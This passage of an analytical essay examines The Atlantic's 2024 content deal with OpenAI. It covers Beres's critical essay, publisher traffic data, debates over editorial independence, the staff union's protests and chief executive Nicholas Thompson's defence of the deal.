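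There he asked why anyone would click on the original if ChatGPT reproduces the news. He compared the experience to reading a headline on a screen in a lift or a taxi, which rarely sends people off to find out more. Meanwhile AI-generated spam was making ordinary search worse. Beres remembered an internet on which people jumped from site to site to discover different perspectives and styles, and he feared that all those websites would become "plumbing for a digital faucet". He expected major publishers to endure, so his worry was about the variety of the web more than about The Atlantic's income. (He also told readers that OpenAI would train on Axel Springer's articles, so by the following May he knew that such deals could include training.)

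It is hard to call one magazine complicit in this, because ChatGPT would summarise the news even without that magazine. The charge fits publishers as a group better, because their licensing deals supply the fresh journalism that the 2023 article predicts will make ChatGPT "more viable as a one-stop shop".

### Which searches a perfect chatbot would remove

Thompson's staff expected a perfect chatbot to reduce visits much more steeply than subscriptions, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Google sends a magazine 100,000 visits a month. Of these, 20,000 come from people who typed the magazine's name, and 1 percent of those people subscribe, for 200 subscriptions. The other 80,000 come from people with general questions, and 0.05 percent of them subscribe, for 40 subscriptions. If a chatbot answers all the general questions, the magazine loses 80 percent of its visits from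 Google but only a sixth of the subscriptions.

The Atlantic's real proportions aren't public. Thompson told The Verge that the magazine did not sort its queries by how many subscriptions they produced, and he assumed that people who search for it by name "probably have a high subscription intent". He is very likely right, but those people must have heard of the magazine somewhere. Someone might find an article about the meaning of life through Google and not search for The Atlantic by name until a year later. If a chatbot replaces that first visit, the later search may never happen, and subscriptions would show the loss only slowly.

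Patel asked what would happen at "Google Zero", his name for the point when Google sends publishers no visitors. He estimated that publishers usually get about 30 percent of their traffic from Google. Thompson thought The Atlantic would be in "a decent spot" as long as a few thousand people a month still used Google to find out how to subscribe. He added that the magazine was "not massively profitable", so any loss would matter.

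Thompson described the OpenAI deal as partly a hedge. As long as AI search worked badly, people would keep using Google, and once it worked well, The Atlantic would already be included. ChatGPT was sending some visitors by then, and because The Atlantic could adjust its paywall, even those who didn't subscribe might read an article and see its advertisements. But Thompson didn't expect these visitors to replace the ones from Google. He said AI search products would "absolutely not" send as many within three years as Google did in 2024.

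### Traffic since the deal

The available data suggest that Beres was right to worry about clicks. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study by the publishers' association AOP, which found that referral traffic to premium UK publishers fell by an average of 7.1 percent in the first half of 2025. The polling company Ipsos, which conducted research for the study, found that an AI Overview on the results page made people 18 percent less likely to click through to a source. Only 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview.

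Those last two figures are based on what people say they would do, and actual clicks may well be rarer. AOP also has an obvious interest in the result. But some publishers have reported steeper losses than its average. The Financial Times said in 2025 that its traffic from search had fallen by 25 to 30 percent.

ChatGPT had not made up for such losses by March 2025, when the Tow Center described click-through traffic as a small part of publishers' referrals and the growth from AI search tools as modest. OpenAI responded that it helps 400 million weekly users "discover quality content", but that figure counts ChatGPT users, not visits to publishers. Publishers can get links without signing a deal. In January 2025, The New York Times received 146,000 visits from Perplexity, the most of any news site, although it blocks Perplexity's crawler.

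Google still matters more. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study of Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, suggests that publishers may need to rethink blocking Google from using their articles for AI, because Google's AI answers are so common and appear above the ordinary results.

The Atlantic has gained subscribers since the deal, which fits Thompson's expectation that subscriptions would hold up. The other half of his forecast is unconfirmed, because the magazine does not seem to have published how many visits it gets from Google or ChatGPT. Outsiders also can't tell whether the OpenAI deal brought in any of the new subscribers.

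### Is it a dead end?

Beres's conclusion requires a premise beyond unreliable output, perhaps that people will abandon a product that makes mistakes, or that the mistakes can't be reduced. Neither looks true so far. In the Reuters Institute's annual surveys, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, which is more trust than the test results justify.

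The Financial Times description that Beres quotes applies to a language model working without web search. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' scores dropped from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from retrieval, which Beres mentions only as something that might reduce mistakes.

He may have meant something narrower, that journalism can't rely on a tool that misquotes it even occasionally. A magazine has good reason to insist on that standard, and a score of 85 percent doesn't meet it. But this is mainly an argument for keeping AI out of the magazine's own articles, as The Atlantic said it was doing. Refusing a deal wouldn't stop ChatGPT from misquoting the magazine. The Tow Center found that ChatGPT attributed quotations to the Times that hadn't appeared there, while the Times was suing OpenAI and blocking its crawlers.

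Beres's 2023 article gives a better reason to expect that chatbots won't send readers on, which matters at least to publishers that need visitors. Some people in the Ipsos research didn't click because the answer told them enough. More accurate answers would meet the objection in the essay, but they would probably also lead more people to stop there. Thompson saw this danger too and hoped AI search companies would not give "a 900 word search result about a 901 word article". The deal limits how much ChatGPT may show, but only to what fair use would allow anyway.

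## How colleagues, critics and the chief executive responded

Few people responded to Beres's essay. Journalists mentioned it in articles about the deal, usually in a sentence or two, and nobody seems to have published a detailed reply. The deal drew a much bigger response, including from the magazine's staff, and later accounts have tended to conflate the two responses.

### Press reactions to the essay

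On the day Beres's essay appeared, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that a journalist at The Atlantic had compared partnerships like the magazine's with OpenAI to a Faustian bargain. The longest summary of the essay is one paragraph in an Ars Technica report, which Creative Collaboration also ran as *Journalists “deeply troubled” by OpenAI’s content deals with Vox, The Atlantic* (2024). The summary is mostly accurate but leaves out Beres's concession that generative AI might turn out fine.

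GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* used the essay as evidence that journalists were pushing back against "coziness with AI firms". It quoted Beres's remark that generative AI had not felt like a friend to the news industry, and also cited Lessin and Bryan Walsh, Vox's editorial director. Three people are weak evidence of a general mood, especially as Lessin runs a publishing company. The staff unions' statements would have supported the point better, but GZERO didn't mention them.

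*Media Companies Like Vox Are Feeding Their Journalists’ Work*, published by the games site Aftermath, approvingly called the essay "pretty critical" but argued that it couldn't repair the damage. It said that whenever a journalist at a publication with an OpenAI contract writes about AI, readers will imagine the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, standing behind the journalist with "a big novelty cheque". It added that ethics and the optics of ethics are often the same thing.

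### Whether the magazine can still cover OpenAI

No article could fully answer this objection, because readers will be suspicious whatever the journalist writes. Aftermath even complained that The Verge's story about its own parent company's deal read as if it were about another outlet, which is roughly how a newsroom behind an editorial firewall ought to write. Still, the suspicion has some basis, because someone reading a gentle article about OpenAI can't tell whether the writer was persuaded or was being careful.

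Harper's Magazine (2024) went further, putting The Atlantic's logo on its October cover, under those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, and calling its rival "a tool of OpenAI". To explain how money might affect coverage, it quoted its cover story by Barry C. Lynn, who expects a publisher that takes payments from Google or Facebook to "think twice" before reporting on them with full force. Harper's conceded that Lynn doesn't directly discuss The Atlantic, and it gave no example of an article The Atlantic had softened.

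An editorial firewall can stop Thompson from killing a story about OpenAI or commissioning a flattering one. In a December 2024 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *Big Tech trends shaping 2025*, he repeated that editors choose what to write about "without input". Beres's essay is consistent with that. Beres discloses the deal in his first sentence, questions Thompson, and tells readers that the newsroom doesn't report to Thompson.

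But a firewall can't stop editors from knowing who pays the magazine. An editor worried about layoffs might drop a story idea without being asked, and neither Thompson nor the readers would ever find out. The owner also has authority over both the editorial and business sides. Beres could therefore sincerely believe his assurance that corporate partnerships have no influence on stories, but he couldn't prove it.

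Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had recently exposed OpenAI's restrictive nondisclosure agreements, asked for a firmer guarantee of editorial independence. Vox's parent company had signed with OpenAI on the same day as The Atlantic. According to the Ars Technica report, Piper said she had "very strong assurances in writing" from her editor in chief that the publication wanted more such coverage and would never interfere with it. She said she would quit if that proved false. The promise covered the person best placed to discourage a story quietly, and her resignation would have made any breach public.

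Thompson said in the December interview that some advertisers would pay The Atlantic more that year than OpenAI would. If so, OpenAI had less financial leverage over the magazine than those advertisers, and magazines have had to manage that kind of conflict for as long as they have sold advertising. A newsroom that refuses a deal may also have a conflict of interest. The New York Times, for example, has a stake in how the public sees OpenAI because it is suing the company.

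Publishing the essay is some evidence of The Atlantic's independence, though not very strong. If anyone had ordered the newsroom to protect its new partner, an essay with that title probably wouldn't have appeared on the day of the announcement. The Atlantic also featured it in its newsletter One Story to Read Today. But the magazine risked little by publishing it, because the essay contains nothing that OpenAI had tried to hide and made the magazine look independent, which is good for business. A harder test is whether The Atlantic kept publishing damaging stories about OpenAI after public attention to the deal had faded.

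The Atlantic continued to publish criticism of OpenAI after the deal. About a week later, its *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* described a "months-long revolt from within" the company and quoted a former employee who accused the leading AI companies of acting against the public interest. In May 2025, *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* (Wong, 2025) portrayed a company that gets what it wants with or without its nonprofit mission. Another article that month, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, described Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*.

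The Atlantic continued to report on OpenAI, and in 2026 it covered Altman's deal with the Pentagon. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI, like its competitor Anthropic, would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic’s red lines* relays The Atlantic's finding that he was already negotiating with the Pentagon when he said this.

These articles make it hard to believe that OpenAI bought the magazine's silence, and calling the magazine "a tool of OpenAI" looks plainly wrong. They don't rule out the subtler influence that Lynn describes. Nobody outside the magazine knows which stories its editors turned down, and a handful of critical articles may not be typical. Comparing coverage of OpenAI before and after the deals, at publications with and without them, would help, but nobody seems to have done this.

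### Walsh's article at Vox

Walsh responded to Vox Media's deal with an article titled "This article is OpenAI training data". The title refers to the training licence, which Beres never mentions.

Walsh compared AI companies to the "paperclip maximizer" in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine that destroys everything else of value because its only goal is to make paperclips. Walsh worried that AI companies would pursue data and market share in a similar way. If their chatbots take away the search traffic that publishers depend on, fewer publishers will be left to write the articles that the chatbots need.

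He shared Beres's sense of déjà vu. After listing the industry's earlier hopes for search engines, video and Facebook, he wrote that "maybe this time Lucy won't pull the football away", a reference to the comic strip Peanuts, in which she always does. His main argument is more specific than Beres's because it explains why the deals might also end badly for the AI companies. A weakness of the argument is that knowing about the danger may not change what any one company does, since each gains from using the articles now, while losing publishers would hurt all of them later.

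### The union statement and the staff letter

On 30 May 2024, the day after the announcement, The Atlantic Union said its members were "deeply troubled" by the agreement and by management's secrecy. The union represents business and technology staff as well as journalists. Staff had learned of the deal largely from outside sources, and when they asked about the terms, both companies referred them to the same outside reporting. The union wanted management to release the terms and then hold an all-hands meeting to answer questions "honestly, clearly, and without spin". The union quoted Lessin's essay in support, but not Beres's.

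Vox Media's union also complained that its members had received no warning. Axios (2024) noted that most such deals were licensing agreements and did not specify changes to newsroom staff, but it read the statements as a sign of broader worry about how AI would affect jobs.

That worry was central by 1 August, when the union presented a letter at a bargaining session. Nearly 60 journalists had signed the letter to Thompson and Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor in chief. NewsGuild of New York's *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024) reports that they accepted there might be a place for AI at The Atlantic. They wanted the company to "stop prioritizing its bottom line" and to offer contract language on AI that would protect their jobs and journalism. They did not demand that the magazine cancel the deal. The union was still asking for the deal's terms and complained that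 Thompson spoke openly about it with reporters while refusing to give staff the details.

The signatories also had new grievances against OpenAI. Dupré reported in *The Atlantic’s Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* that they complained ChatGPT invented links to its partners' sites, including The Atlantic's, and sent readers to sites that had summarised the magazine's reporting. They also objected to OpenAI's demand, in the lawsuit with the Times, that reporters hand over their notes and interview memos. The complaint about links was especially awkward for management because proper links were among the deal's main promises, though OpenAI's search product was not yet widely available.

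Bross replied that the company's leaders agreed with the union's "general principles". They had offered not to publish AI-made content "without human review and editorial oversight", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Journalists at 'The Atlantic' Demand Assurances Their Jobs Will Be Protected*. The union's negotiators answered that the company had "flatly refused" to promise not to replace employees with AI. The offer didn't address that fear, because a magazine could lay off writers and have the remaining editors review AI-written articles. The Atlantic already said it didn't use AI to create its journalism, but management can change that policy much more easily than a contract.

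The Atlantic and its union had been negotiating since 2022. Around the end of 2024 they reached tentative three-year agreements, the first for both of the union's units. NewsGuild said the agreements would raise wages by an average of 17 percent and include "guardrails on the use of AI". In MediaPost's *Unionized Workers Attain A Contract Deal With 'The Atlantic'*, David A. Graham, a staff writer on the bargaining committee, said the deal gave workers the "strong protections" they deserved. The amount OpenAI was paying for their work remained secret.

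### How the title became the newsroom's opinion

At first, journalists attributed the phrase "devil's bargain" to Beres alone. Aftermath credited "one affected writer", and GZERO named him. By January 2025, some were attributing it to the magazine. The description of TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), a podcast interview with Thompson, credits "The Atlantic's newsroom". The interviewer told Thompson that his "own magazine" had used the phrase, and Thompson didn't correct him. In January 2026, in Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine*, Thompson said that "our journalism side" had run a story called "The Deal with the Devil".

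Many of the magazine's journalists objected to the deal, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they agreed with Beres's essay. Their reasons for objecting were partly different from his. The union raised secrecy first and then job protection, and Beres discusses neither.

"Devil's bargain" isn't a very good summary of the essay either. In the Faust legend, the devil gives Faust what he promised and takes his soul later, but Beres ends by doubting that the technology will deliver what publishers hope for. He doesn't seem to have said anything more about the deal in public, so it's unclear what he meant by the phrase.

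### Thompson's defence

Thompson told TechStuff that some of the editorial team "were not fully supportive" of the deal. He said that he doesn't tell them what to write and "they don't tell me what to do". He was completely sure that the deal was good for The Atlantic, immediately and in the long term, and for the journalism industry in the long term.

The chief executive thought that journalists opposed the deal because they distrusted OpenAI and considered the payment unfair. He replied to the second complaint that the other large AI companies had trained on the magazine's work and paid nothing. OpenAI therefore paid more than they did, but that doesn't show the price was fair. He was less certain about the length of the contract. Reported prices for training data had dropped substantially since May, and he wondered whether he should have signed for five years.

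He said two arguments had changed some people's minds. One was that OpenAI had already scraped the magazine, so it was too late for a version of ChatGPT trained without The Atlantic's articles. Blocking OpenAI's crawlers wouldn't be enough, because people copy articles to other sites. He had seen this with his own history of the Cold War, *The Hawk and the Dove*, which ended up in training data although he had never licensed it. This is a good reason to take money for old articles, but a weaker reason to license new ones, which OpenAI hadn't yet collected.

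Thompson's other argument was a reply to Lessin. He said The Atlantic gets more of its subscribers through Facebook advertisements than in any other way, so a rule against all deals with technology companies would be absurd, though critics could still call this particular deal stupid. The example also shows that the magazine depends on a platform more than its subscription revenue suggests. The only evidence of how many minds he changed is his own account, and nearly 60 journalists signed the letter two months after the announcement.

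Thompson told Masters of Scale in 2026 that the deal had brought him "the most hate and the most anger internally". He described his defense of it at an all-hands meeting as "quite aggressive". He said he had never doubted the decision and remained "100% confident".

However, he had become more critical of the AI companies, or at least spoke about them more harshly. He said they had taken the magazine's articles "clearly in violation of our terms of service" and then built competing products. Google's search engine had at least sent readers back to the sites it copied, but he thought AI companies had not yet offered publishers anything as useful, and that one-time licensing fees were not enough. By then The Atlantic was blocking AI crawlers with Cloudflare's help and had joined a lawsuit, though he didn't say against whom.

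Beres or Walsh could have said much of this. Thompson can hold these views and still defend the deal because he now compares it with what he thinks many other publishers did, which was to "stomp your feet and be frustrated". The deal is much easier to defend by that comparison than by his claim a year earlier that it would be good for journalism in the long term.
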